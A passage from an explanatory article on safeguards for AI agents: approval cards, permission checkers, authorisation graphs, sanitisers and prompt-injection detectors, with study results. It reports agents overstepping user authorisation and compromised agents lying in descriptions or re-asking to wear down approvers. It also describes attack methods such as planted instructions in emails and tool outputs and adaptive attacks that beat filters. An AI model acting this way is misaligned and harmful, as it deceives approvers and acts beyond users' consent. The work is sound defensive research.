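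An approval card built only from the tool call shows roughly as much as the second row of the table, which gives the exact recipient and file. With that information, people still approved 43% of the violations. The volunteers also knew they were there to judge requests, and half the requests were bad. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare.

Their system can also block an action without asking anyone. It records which files the agent used to make each new file, so it can trace report.csv back to the raw invoices. This tracking flagged 107 of 120 scripted violations in a test. In separate runs with an agent built on a small language model, blocking whatever the tracking flagged or could not determine cut attacked runs with a harmful action from 52 to 6 out of 120. It also reduced completed harmless tasks from 104 to 100 out of 120. When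 part of the record was missing, the agent completed only 77% of harmless tasks. Software with a full history seems better suited to this job than a person with half a minute, if the user has stated the restriction and every tool reports what it does.

### Asking until someone says yes

A compromised agent can also ask again after a refusal. It needs only one mistake from the approver, so its chances grow with each request. If the approver misses a bad request with probability *p*, and the agent gets *k* independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is

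```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

An approver who misses one bad request in five will let at least one through 49% of the time if an attacker tries three times, and 89% of the time if the attacker tries ten.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated such an attack on their gateway. Without limits on the number of requests, it succeeded every time. The gateway normally allows one pending request per session, merges identical retries, and locks the agent out after three refusals. With these limits on, the attack still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. Requiring a one-time code was slightly worse, at 65% to 70%, because passing on the code gave the agent another prompt to use.

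These figures come from a program that stood in for a person and made errors at rates the researchers chose. The program just had several chances to make the same mistake, without getting tired or annoyed. A real person might become suspicious after refusing the same payment twice, or might give in to stop the interruptions. The researchers also examined existing software for running agents. They could measure repeated requests in seven systems, and none of the seven limited those requests within a run.

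In a separate simulation, the researchers assumed that each prompt made the next approval more likely. Under their central assumptions, 35% of attacks succeeded when the agent asked about every action, and 62% succeeded when it asked about none. Asking only about amounts and new payees did slightly better than asking about everything, at 31%. Of those 31 percentage points, 25 came from actions that ran without a prompt because they involved neither a payment nor a new payee. The ranking of the policies changed when the researchers assumed that people tire faster or slower, so how many prompts are too many depends on a rate they had to guess.

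## Can a model tell what a request permits?

People overlook much of what an approval screen shows them, which strengthens the case for having a model compare the action with the request. That only works if the model can tell what the request permits, which is hard even when the user and the agent are honest and the files contain nothing deceptive.

A permission checker has to recognise both dangerous actions, such as deleting a live database, and actions outside what this particular user allowed. It can usually identify the danger from the command, but what is allowed depends on the user. A force-push can destroy colleagues' work and still be exactly what the user asked for. A payment of 240 dollars to Dana Kessler looks routine, but it is wrong if the user owes the money to Dana Ruiz.

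An agent that avoids harm may still exceed its instructions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents doing so. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's code there from the user's account. Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents did something the user had not authorised 19.2% of the time. In matched tasks, the rate was 17.9% when the extra action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, so the prospect of harm made little difference. More reasoning effort had almost no effect. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% of runs in which they didn't, although the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

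### Two users and one sentence

Suppose two users each have Dana Kessler and Dana Ruiz in their address books, and each types "Tell Dana I'm running late and send her the 240 I owe". The first means Kessler and the second means Ruiz, but both agents guess Kessler, so the checker receives the same words and the same payment call in both cases. Approving both payments sends the second user's money to the wrong person, while blocking both stops the first user's correct payment.

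Suppose the checker blocks this call with probability *b*. Over many such pairs of users,

```
miss rate + false-block rate = (1 − b) + b = 100%
```

A more cautious checker makes fewer misses but more false blocks. Neither more caution nor more capability can bring the sum of the two error rates below 100%, because the checker receives the same information for both users. The sum falls only if the checker receives something that differs between them, such as a calendar entry for the dinner or the user's answer to "Which Dana?".

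The same sum is a useful measure of real checkers. A perfect checker would score 0%, and one that blocks authorised and unauthorised actions equally often would score 100%.

### Three checkers and 128 tasks

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks from operations, the routine work of keeping a company's software running. The agent had to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files or branches. A typical request was to cancel "my stale jobs" for a range of ticket numbers, on a system that also held other people's jobs. An answer key listed the targets the agent was allowed to change in each task, and an action that affected anything else counted as out of scope.

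Each product's own agent did the tasks, and the researchers recorded every action that reached the checker. The last column adds the two error rates:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 91% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 103% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 111% |

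All three totals are close to 100%. The Claude Code checker blocked more than the Codex one, but it was not clearly better at choosing what to block. For each product, Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the share of authorised actions blocked and the share of out-of-scope actions blocked.

The samples are small, especially for Claude Code, and the checker model's decisions varied between runs. It originally missed 13 of the 24 Claude Code actions. When the researchers ran the same model on the same actions twice more, it missed 10 in one run and 16 in the other.

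When the user named the exact target, each of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action on at most 3% of requests. When the request gave a range of tickets, Qwen Code did so on 34% of requests, Claude Code on 38% and Codex on 63%.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found the same pattern with older models and no checker. They wrote 2,208 versions of requests for 69 kinds of operations task, varying how clearly each version identified its target. Among runs in which the agent acted, 9.6% affected a wrong target when the request named a unique one, compared with 75.1% when the request said something like "the old one", which fitted several candidates. Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but raising the stakes hardly changed how often they acted, from 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained to 64.0% when it would spread to shared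 systems and be impossible to undo.

### Stronger models and more information

One possible remedy is a better checker, so Yang and colleagues sent the recorded requests, unchanged, to a stronger model from each product's vendor. Misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 out of 35 for Qwen Code. Claude Code appeared to improve greatly, with misses falling from 10 to 1 out of 24.

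The change with the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, came entirely from refusals, not from any improvement in telling authorised from unauthorised actions. Claude Code's checker normally clears most of its false alarms in its second, reasoning stage, but Opus 5.5 refused all 197 requests at that stage. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block, so every action the quick first stage had stopped stayed blocked. On 224 authorised actions from a separate set of tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134 (about 10% to 60%).

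The researchers also gave nine models the same 227 recorded actions, using one procedure based on Qwen Code's checker. Miss rates ranged from 29% to 87%. The setting that best separated the two kinds of action still missed 29% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 30% of the authorised ones, error rates that add up to 59%. That is much better than the products did, but it would still be a poor guard for irreversible actions.

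Giving the models more information didn't reliably help either. By default, they received the request and the tool calls. Adding what the tools had returned raised the overall share of out-of-scope actions they missed from 58% to 62%, and adding each target's current owner and status brought it back to 59%. False blocks fell from 25% to 16%. With both additions, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

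The reason seems to be that the checker can't use a fact about a target to decide whether an action is permitted without a rule to apply to it. For example, the fact that a job belongs to a colleague rules out cancelling it only if the user meant to cancel just their own jobs.

### One sentence about scope

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the tools had returned. These rules concerned who owned the target, which software it belonged to, or whether it was in the test or live environment.

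Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the missing limits. For one file-cleanup task, it allowed the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to the user, Alex, and to the "auth" component. It didn't list the files themselves. The three products' checkers then judged the same recorded actions again:

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
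|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The table's miss rates cover all 143 out-of-scope actions, and the paper's summary gives the same range for the 132 with unstated rules. Both kinds of error fell, which changing the model had never achieved. The sum of the two error rates dropped from over 100% to between 10% and 29%. Only the fall in Codex's false blocks was small enough that it might be due to chance.

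The extra facts became useful once the checker had the rule. In the common procedure, stating the scope cut misses from 58% to 9%, and adding the tools' results cut them to 2%. The effect was clearest for commands that cancelled a job by its ID number. A checker given such a command and the rule "only Alex's jobs" still missed 60% of the violations, because the command didn't show whose job it was. With the earlier search results, it missed 4%. Similarly, the sentence "pay the Dana I had dinner with on Friday" would be of little use to a checker that can't read the calendar.

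Some errors remained because Codex's checker can approve an unauthorised action if it rates the risk low enough. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating, so it had evidently interpreted the rule correctly. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually noting that the action was small or reversible.

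Stating the scope also helped the agents. When all three products repeated the 128 tasks this way, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex did so in 99%, up from 34%. Qwen Code reached only 49%, partly because it kept trying to write to a memory file without permission. Before any checker was involved, stating the scope could therefore have prevented much of what looked like a failure of checking.

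Yang and colleagues tested this remedy only with sentences they wrote from the answer key, so every one was complete and correct. A user who could reliably write such a sentence would have less need of a checker. The researchers did not test partial or mistaken sentences, or measure how often an agent would have to ask for the missing limits.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) provides separate evidence that written boundaries help. Beno, who works for a company that makes approval software, tested models that write no text and only return a probability for each question on a list. Each question was about a rule, such as whether an action permanently deletes data. With a one-sentence definition of each rule, a model called Jev 1.14 detected 89.3% of the hazards but raised false alarms on 30.6% of harmless actions. With examples of what each rule did and did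 not cover, it detected 98.2% and raised false alarms on 4.8%.

Recall improved for all 23 models in that comparison. For the stronger ones, it made almost no difference whether the examples named specific commands or only described them, so the models seem to have learned which actions the rules cover and not just a list of words to match. But Beno's rules are the same for every user, so even a precise definition of "permanently deletes data" doesn't specify which data a particular user wanted to keep.

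### Whose rule did the agents break?

A fair objection to the figures of 54% to 93% is that it seems odd to fault the checker for not enforcing a rule that nobody gave it.

The 128 tasks come from AmPermBench, an earlier benchmark that Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They call the answer key a "mechanical application" of the limits in each prompt. That description fits a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". But the researchers deliberately dropped the word "my" from the broadest version of each request, which asked the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets. The answer key still permits only the user's own jobs, and it lists another job for ticket 4812 as one to preserve. A team leader who typed those words might well have wanted both jobs cancelled. Only asking the user could have settled this, but the prompts discouraged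 it by telling agents to act without a follow-up question if the workspace gave them enough information.

People do not normally need to be told to leave a colleague's work alone. Anthropic's checker has a similar default rule for shared resources and jobs that the agent didn't create. Under this rule, approving the deletion of someone else's files is an error even if the user never mentioned ownership.

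But the agent didn't create the user's own jobs either. A checker that can't tell who owns a job has to apply the rule to all of them, so it will block much of what the user asked for. This is the same problem as with the two Danas, and it is consistent with the high rates of false blocks.

Given this objection, the figures are poor estimates of how well a model applies a rule it has. They are better estimates of what happens when users don't state their limits, as in the Dana example. These failures still matter, because the harm to a colleague whose job disappears is much the same in either case. Because the tasks are deliberately ambiguous, the figures don't show how often such requests come up in ordinary work.

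Ji and colleagues tested only Claude Code, in April 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 81.0% of the unauthorised ones went through. Some of these got through without being checked because Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside the project without review. When the usual command was missing, the agent often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects, and those edits made up 93 of the 253 actions. Among the 160 actions the checker did review, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. These two error rates add up to 102%.

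With the checker on, the share of tasks completed safely rose only from 29.7% to 32.8%. This agrees with the November result, but both studies use the same tasks and answer key, so the objection about unstated rules applies to both.

### Why other tests give much lower error rates

The March 2026 figures from Anthropic, 17% misses on real overreaching actions and 0.4% false blocks on its staff's tool calls, are far better. So is the 89% of plainly dangerous commands that the checker caught in the study of paid testers. The tests of Claude Code's checker can be put in order of how much the command alone gives away:

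| Test | What made the action wrong | Missed | Authorised or harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, March | Visible in the command | 5.7% | Not measured on this set |
| 1,053 plainly dangerous commands, August | Visible in the command | 11% | Not reported |
| 52 real overreaching actions, March | Danger visible, permission in doubt | 17% | 0.4%, on separate real traffic |
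| AmPermBench, April, reviewed actions only | Wrong owner, ticket or environment | 70% | 32% |
| The same tasks, November | Wrong owner, ticket or environment | 54% | 37% |

The checker's model and instructions changed during the year, so the rows aren't a controlled comparison. But the March figures come from a single version, which missed three times as many overreaching actions as attempts to send data out. Claude Code's checker seems good at recognising danger but much weaker at deciding whether the user allowed a particular action.

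Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from the misses it examined. In most of them, the checker correctly identified the force-push or deletion but misjudged whether something the user had said amounted to consent. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the checker's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It also says that switching to the checker is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action by hand.

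The 17% is uncertain because it represents about nine misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include mistakes that nobody noticed. Unnoticed mistakes are likely to be the plausible ones, such as cancelling a job with nearly the right name. The 0.4% is limited evidence that the checker understands requests, because most tool calls in everyday programming raise no question of scope and a checker can approve them correctly without understanding the request.

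None of these tests involved a payment to a person. Going by the table, though, a $240 payment to the wrong Dana belongs with the last two rows, since only the payee is wrong.

### When a "yes" is not permission

If the request doesn't settle the scope, the agent can ask the user, but something then has to interpret the answer. Anthropic describes cases where its checker found "approval-shaped evidence", such as the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session, and stopped checking.

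The payment to Dana offers plenty of chances for the same mistake:

- The agent mentions that it is ready to pay Dana Kessler and asks whether it should also apologise for the delay. The user types "sure". That certainly answers the question about the apology, and it may or may not cover the payment.
- The user types "yes, if that's the Dana from Friday". This is permission only if a fact is true, and the agent may not be able to check it.
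- The user agrees to a payment of 240 dollars. The service then reports that the ordinary transfer is unavailable, and the agent switches to an instant one with a fee. The "yes" came before the fee and before the payment became impossible to recall.
- The user types "fine, whatever you think". A model could read this as blanket permission or as irritation.

A good model would probably get most of these right most of the time, and it would do better than a keyword search for "yes" because it can use the user's whole sentence, including the condition. But the user may not have decided the point in question. Someone who typed "sure" while thinking about the apology has no settled intention about the payment for the model to detect.

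### Facts from conversation, permission from CONFIRM

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that normal conversation between the user and the agent can supply facts that an action needs, but not permission for it. The user gives permission only by typing the exact word CONFIRM in reply to a display of that action. The display tells the user that any other text is not authorisation.

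Their example is an airline customer who wants to cancel a booking. The airline's rules depend on the reason, so the system asks for one and offers a list that includes illness, weather and a change of plan. The customer's answer supplies the missing fact but does not authorise the cancellation, even though someone who gives a reason plainly seems to want to cancel. If the rules allow it, the system then shows the exact cancellation and the refund and waits for CONFIRM. Software writes this display rather than the agent, as in the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built.

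The graph keeps track of what each permission depends on. It has three kinds of entry: things the user has authorised, facts from trusted sources, and consequences worked out from the two. Each entry has a version number that goes up when the entry changes. A consequence counts as authorised only if it is up to date and meets one of three conditions, which the developer chooses in advance:

```
inherit:  the user authorised everything it rests on
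bounded:  the same, and a stated limit also holds
confirm:  the user confirmed this consequence, in this version
```

If a user sets a limit of 100 dollars for a flight that costs 80, the payment can go ahead. If the fare rises to 120, the system recalculates the payment, finds that it exceeds the limit and asks the user about the limit. It doesn't change anything else, including any permission for a second passenger. The "confirm" condition is for consequences that the tool call doesn't show. If a customer pays a 348-dollar fare with a 500-dollar certificate that gives no change, the call shows the fare and the certificate but not the loss of 152 dollars, so the customer has to approve that loss separately.

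The software checks each action before it runs. It allows the action if nothing is missing and blocks it if a business rule forbids it, whatever the user says. Otherwise it requests the smallest set of missing facts or permissions, updates the graph and checks again. Each CONFIRM permits one action once, and that permission lapses if the details change before the action runs. The "yes" that came before the fee therefore doesn't authorize the action, and neither does the stray "sure", because the software accepts only CONFIRM.

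Wang and colleagues tested the system on 50 airline and 114 retail customer-service tasks with three models, 492 runs in all. They compared it with an agent that had only written policies to follow and with three existing guard systems. An unsafe change was one that broke the company's policy or lacked adequate authorisation. Added up over all the runs, the results were:

| System | Runs with an unsafe change | Tasks completed |
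|---|---|---|
| Written policy only | 75 | 366 |
| AgentSpec | 41 | 361 |
| ToolGuard | 43 | 312 |
| Progent | 45 | 291 |
| Authorization Closure Graph | 8 | 379 |

The new system had by far the fewest unsafe runs and completed slightly more tasks than the unguarded agent, so it didn't avoid unsafe runs merely by refusing more. Two instances of GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether each change was safe, without knowing which system had made it, and a person settled their disagreements.

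The results don't show how much the exact word CONFIRM adds, because the researchers did not test a version in which a model interpreted an ordinary "yes". The version of AgentSpec in this comparison also required confirmation of the exact action, and it still had 41 unsafe runs. Other parts of the design clearly mattered. On the airline tasks, the full system had 6 unsafe runs out of 150. It had 18 when it did not ask for separate approval of consequences such as the lost 152 dollars, and 14 when it still asked for missing information but discarded permissions between actions.

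A second test looked at approvals that had gone out of date. The researchers built 936 cases from 13 recorded actions, and in most of them a fact or permission changed after the user had approved. A system that relied on the old approval acted unsafely in 702 cases. The graph never acted unsafely, and with up to four questions to the user it reached the right outcome in 91.7% of cases. The researchers chose how often things changed, so the test doesn't measure how often approvals go out of date in real use. It does show that recording an approval accurately is not enough if the software never checks whether the facts and permissions behind it still hold.

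For every tool, a developer has to write down in advance which facts matter, which consequences need approval and which rules the user can't override. The system also assumes that the reply comes from the user, since CONFIRM is not a secret. The main test used customers simulated by a language model. Real customers may type "yes, confirm" and not understand why the same display appears again.

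## What happens when a model describes or cleans the text being checked

In the airline system that Wang and colleagues built, software writes the display that the customer confirms. Many agents instead use a language model to write the display or to handle another step just before the check. The model may classify a request to decide whether it needs approval, act as a sanitiser that removes or rewrites suspect content in text before anyone uses or sends it, or describe the action to the approver.

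In all of these jobs, the model may read text that an outsider wrote, such as an email or a web page, and the check depends on what the model produces. A one-time code protects nothing if the model has labelled a payment as routine and the software therefore never asks for the code. If the model wrongly labels a share *q* of unauthorised payments as routine, and the check catches a share *c* of those it receives, the system catches

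```
c × (1 − q)
```

With a perfect check and a *q* of 10%, one unauthorised payment in ten still goes through. An attacker who can write some of the text can raise *q* by finding wording the model gets wrong.

### Classifiers that block a password confirmation

A detector is a small model that reads whatever a tool returns and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction, so that software can remove it before the agent reads it. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text that agents' tools produce. In one task, a user wants to change a password and pay a bill, and the password tool returns "Password updated." One detector, PIGuard, gave that output the highest possible injection score. Across harmless tasks from AgentDojo, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of tool outputs, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

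Adjusting a detector to flag less harmless text makes it miss more planted instructions. Liu adjusted each detector so that it flagged only 1% of harmless text. PIGuard then caught 95.1% of the planted instructions in BIPIA, another public test set, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's developers had trained it on more than 1,100 examples from BIPIA. The best detector on AgentDojo, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% there and 37.7% on BIPIA.

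Detectors seem to work on text that resembles their training material, so a good published score is weak evidence of how well one would handle a particular bank's messages. Liu also used only fixed attacks, and expects lower detection rates against an attacker who targets a specific detector.

### A message on its way to Dana

A sanitiser can do more damage than a detector because it changes the text. Suppose the restaurant emails the user about last week's dinner, and the user asks the agent to pass the news on to Dana. The agent drafts this message:

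```
The restaurant billed us twice. Do not pay the second
invoice of 240. For your refund, text your card number
to +1 555 0177.
```

An intruder in the restaurant's email account added the request for a card number to an otherwise genuine email. A sanitiser reads the draft before it goes out, and it might return any of these:

| What the sanitiser returns | What happens |
|---|---|
| "The restaurant billed us twice. Do not pay the second invoice of 240." | Dana gets the genuine news |
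| The whole draft, slightly reworded | Dana gets the intruder's request, in a message from a friend |
| "The restaurant billed us twice. Pay the second invoice of 240." | Dana pays a bill that nobody owes |
| "The restaurant billed us twice. Do not pay the second invoice of 24." | Dana may pay the 240, thinking the warning is about another invoice |

The hostile sentence could survive because many sanitisers look for orders addressed to an AI, and this one is addressed to Dana. The word "not" could disappear because "Do not pay" is phrased as an order, and a model that removes orders may cut or soften it. A sanitiser that rewrites text also regenerates every word, including the amount, which needed no cleaning.

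The user's approval may not help, depending on when the sanitiser runs. If the sanitiser changes the draft after the user approves it, Dana receives a message that the user never saw. A worse case is when the approval card shows the cleaned text but the messaging tool sends the original, because the user then approves a request for a card number without seeing it. The sanitiser should therefore finish before the user sees anything, and the tool should send exactly the text shown for approval.

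### How sanitisers do under attack

Most research is about cleaning the text that an agent reads. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, also tested a model that cleans what the agent sends. Their "minimiser" rewrites the arguments of a tool call to remove private information that the task doesn't need. In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o as the agent, it cut the share of successful attacks from 58% to 18%. It also removed details that tasks needed, and the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 83% to 70%.

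Their sanitiser for incoming text did better. No attack succeeded, and the agent completed 74% of tasks. With both models in place, it completed 58%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that repeatedly went worse with the sanitiser, and attributed two to its deletions and seven to the agent. They counted failed tasks, so their figures don't show how often a sanitiser drops a "not" from a message that still looks fine.

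The sanitiser's perfect score was measured against attacks written before it existed. The researchers then tried harder attacks in stages on AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks. Fixed attacks disguised as harmless data succeeded 12.5% of the time, and attacks that adapted to the defence added 17.5 percentage points, for a total of 30%. PromptArmor, a filter that finds and deletes suspect text, let through 75.5% in the same test. Standard attacks accounted for 8 of those points, disguised ones for 64 and adaptive ones for only 3.5.

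*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that adaptive attacks made more difference against other filters. The simulated attacker had six rounds to improve each planted instruction and learned only whether earlier versions had worked.

| Filter | What it does | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Flags text | 0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Flags text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
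| DataFilter | Cleans text | 12.6% | 33.4% |

The figures in the table are for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive attacks got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. Nearly all the fixed attacks failed against Claude Haiku 4.5 even without a filter. A low attack success rate may therefore be due to the agent rather than the filter, and current agents would probably do better than those in the table. On every model, PIGuard and ProtectAI also cut the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half.

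Attacks succeeded most often when the user's request was vague. With PIGuard in place and GPT-4o-mini as the agent, adaptive attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user had left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list", compared with 17.3% when the user had fully specified the task. A filter that searches for suspicious orders has little to detect in a to-do list, because planted text can look like any other item.

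These results fit a wider pattern. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) recounts an earlier test of twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attackers beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. The paper concludes that, for an agent with tools, prompt injection is a problem of authorisation, not content. Even a message with clean content may be one the user never asked the agent to send.

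Some sanitisers have better results. *PISanitizer* (2025) reports that its method stayed effective against several adaptive attacks, though the same people designed the defence and the attacks. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes a sanitiser that deletes only the words that give an AI system instructions, instead of rewriting the text. It cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 34% to 3% without reducing the number of completed tasks. A sanitiser that only deletes can't add a new amount, but it could delete a "not", so the approver needs to see the result.

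### When the agent describes its own action

A model's description of an action can mislead the approver, even though it doesn't change the payload. Kodathala and colleagues measured this effect in the experiment with 15 language models from nine vendors as approvers. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. It saw every request in three views: the agent's own description, a card that trusted software had built from the tool call, and the same card without the agent's explanation. Each model made four decisions per request in each view, for 6,120 decisions across all models.

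| | Agent's description | Card built by software |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused, all models | 30% | 98% |
| Lowest and highest model | 13% and 52% | 90% and 100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

Every model caught more attacks from the card than from the agent's description. When the agent had added a recipient or lied about what it was doing, the models caught all of the attacks from the card but none from the description. The description was enough to catch one kind of attack, which used a web address resembling a familiar one, because the agent repeated the suspicious address. The card was weakest when the agent had swapped in a plausible value, and the models accepted 12% of those attacks even though they could see the details.

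Some descriptions of attacks were identical to descriptions of harmless requests. No approver could tell these apart, however capable.

Most of the false refusals came from the placeholder text in the message bodies, which the card showed and the description did not. The models cited it in 88 of their 103 refusals of harmless cards. Without those 88, the false refusal rate would have been about 2%. The models would still have caught 92% of attacks if every refusal that mentioned the placeholder counted as a miss, so the placeholder doesn't explain the high catch rate.

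A second test replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack from AgentDojo. Each time, the agent claimed to be doing what the user wanted while requesting what the attacker wanted. Two programs stood in for approvers:

| Simulated approver | Agent's description | Software-built card | Card without the agent's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares what it sees with the task | 54% of attacks succeeded | 3% | – |
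| Trusts the agent's words when it sees any | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The remaining 3% were actions the policy allowed without asking anyone. The accurate card made no difference for the trusting approver while the agent's explanation was still on it.

Removing the explanation changed at most 2 of each language model's 34 decisions, so the 15 models did not behave like the trusting program. People may behave differently, but the experiment included none. Without an explanation, a user may find an unfamiliar action harder to understand, but a payment of 240 dollars to a named person needs little explanation.

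The problem also exists in widely used software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's server send the user a question. Kodathala and colleagues tested the MCP software kit with a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another. The user would have received the same question for both, and both payments went ahead after "accept". The MCP specification already includes an instruction for developers to use a different mode for sensitive requests. Of the ten agent-building kits the researchers examined, only OpenClaw came with a card that makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of what it shows.

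### The same details, written by software

Ordinary software can do much of this work without understanding the text. For a payment, it can require fixed fields, as the gateway does, and give each field a type, so the amount has to be a number, not a sentence. A sanitiser has nothing to rewrite in a payment in this form.

A message needs at least one field for free text, which software can display but not judge. The card that Kodathala and colleagues designed follows rules that make the display hard to manipulate:

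- The title lists every recipient, account, web address and file path, including a blind copy.
- Values appear in quotation marks with their type, so that two different actions never look the same.
- Unusual characters appear as visible codes, and a long run of blank characters becomes a marker with a count.
- Long text is cut off, with a warning and a button to show the rest.
- Names that the agent chose for its fields appear in a separate part of the card, so they can't pass for labels that the software wrote.
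- The agent's explanation is closed by default and labelled untrusted.

If a compromised agent added a second number to the message for Dana, a simplified card might look like this:

```
SEND TEXT to "+1 555 0142", "+1 555 0199"
Warning:  2 recipients, "+1 555 0199" is new
Text:     "The restaurant billed us twice. Do not pay
          the second invoice of 240."
Agent's explanation (UNTRUSTED): "Telling Dana the news."
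```

The user can see the second number whether or not the agent mentions it. But the software would also show "Pay the second invoice" with no sign that a word was missing. If a sanitiser has to run, software can compare its output with the draft and highlight every changed word, or hold the message if a number has changed. A rule that looks for a missing "not" would be less reliable, since a draft might say "avoid paying" or "ignore the invoice" instead.

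Marking unusual characters is safer than deleting them, because a card can mark them and leave the payload intact. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) considers attacks in which an outsider's text imitates the structure of trusted data. To stop these attacks, a sanitiser has to strip a wide range of characters, many of which appear in web addresses and file paths. In the paper's tests, stripping them lowered the attacks' success rate but left agents much less able to do their work.

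It is harder to tell what an agent's action will do in a web browser, because the page supplies the button labels. A button labeled "Save draft" might submit a transfer. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a browser that reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form it is about to submit. It shows these details in its own part of the window, where the page can't change them, along with whether they came from the user's request or from the page.

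In 24 test scenarios with five openly available models, 68% to 100% of attacks succeeded without the card, depending on the model, and none succeeded with it. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks, and the card wrongly blocked none. A program again stood in for the user, so the result shows that the card contained what an approver needed but doesn't show whether people would read it.

### Permission checkers under attack

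Permission checkers also read text before an action runs, and some have resisted attacks far better than the sanitisers. In the July 2026 tests that Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 attempts against each Claude model got past auto mode. A successful attack would have leaked sensitive data, committed financial fraud or stolen login details, and the user could not have undone the damage.

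Trajectory Labs also ran the agents without their checkers:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models, average | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack on their own, which left the checker very few to stop. Assuming that all three models faced the full 720 attempts without the checker, 0.09% is about two successful attacks out of 2,160. The zero is therefore good evidence about the whole product but very weak evidence about the checker. Codex's reviewer had more attacks left to stop, and it stopped about 70% of them.

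Only Codex's reviewer receives the tools' results, but the test can't show whether that design is better, because the gap between the agents was already there without the checkers.

The number of attempts also makes the result look more precise than it is. The testers ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, but an attack that fails once will often fail again. With 72 independent tests and no successes, the real success rate could still be about 4%. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not against the checkers. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the Codex figure may already have been out of date.

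*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to test the checker separately from the agent. In one task, a landlord's notice raises the rent, and the agent has to update a standing payment. A planted instruction tells the agent to use the same tool to change a different standing payment. If the agent ignores the instruction, an ordinary test counts the attack as a failure without showing whether the checker would have allowed the change. Sharma and colleagues put such calls directly to five defences, including auto mode, whether or not an agent had proposed them. The defences differed widely in how many unneeded actions they would have allowed, and the researchers could not have predicted these differences from the usual attack success rates.

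Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, comes closer to testing the checker alone. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions, and the checker at first missed 12% of them. Anthropic strengthened it mainly by supplying facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% figure does not estimate the miss rate in everyday use.

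OpenAI's own tests gave similar results. Trębacz and colleagues report that in April 2026 the Codex reviewer refused 99.3% of artificial prompt injections that tried to run an outsider's code or send data out. The figure fell to 90.2% when they included destructive deletions and tampering with data, although they considered many of the extra misses too minor to matter. People and automated systems trying to break the reviewer also found ways to mislead it into approving commands the user had not approved. OpenAI is fixing these weaknesses but does not expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees.

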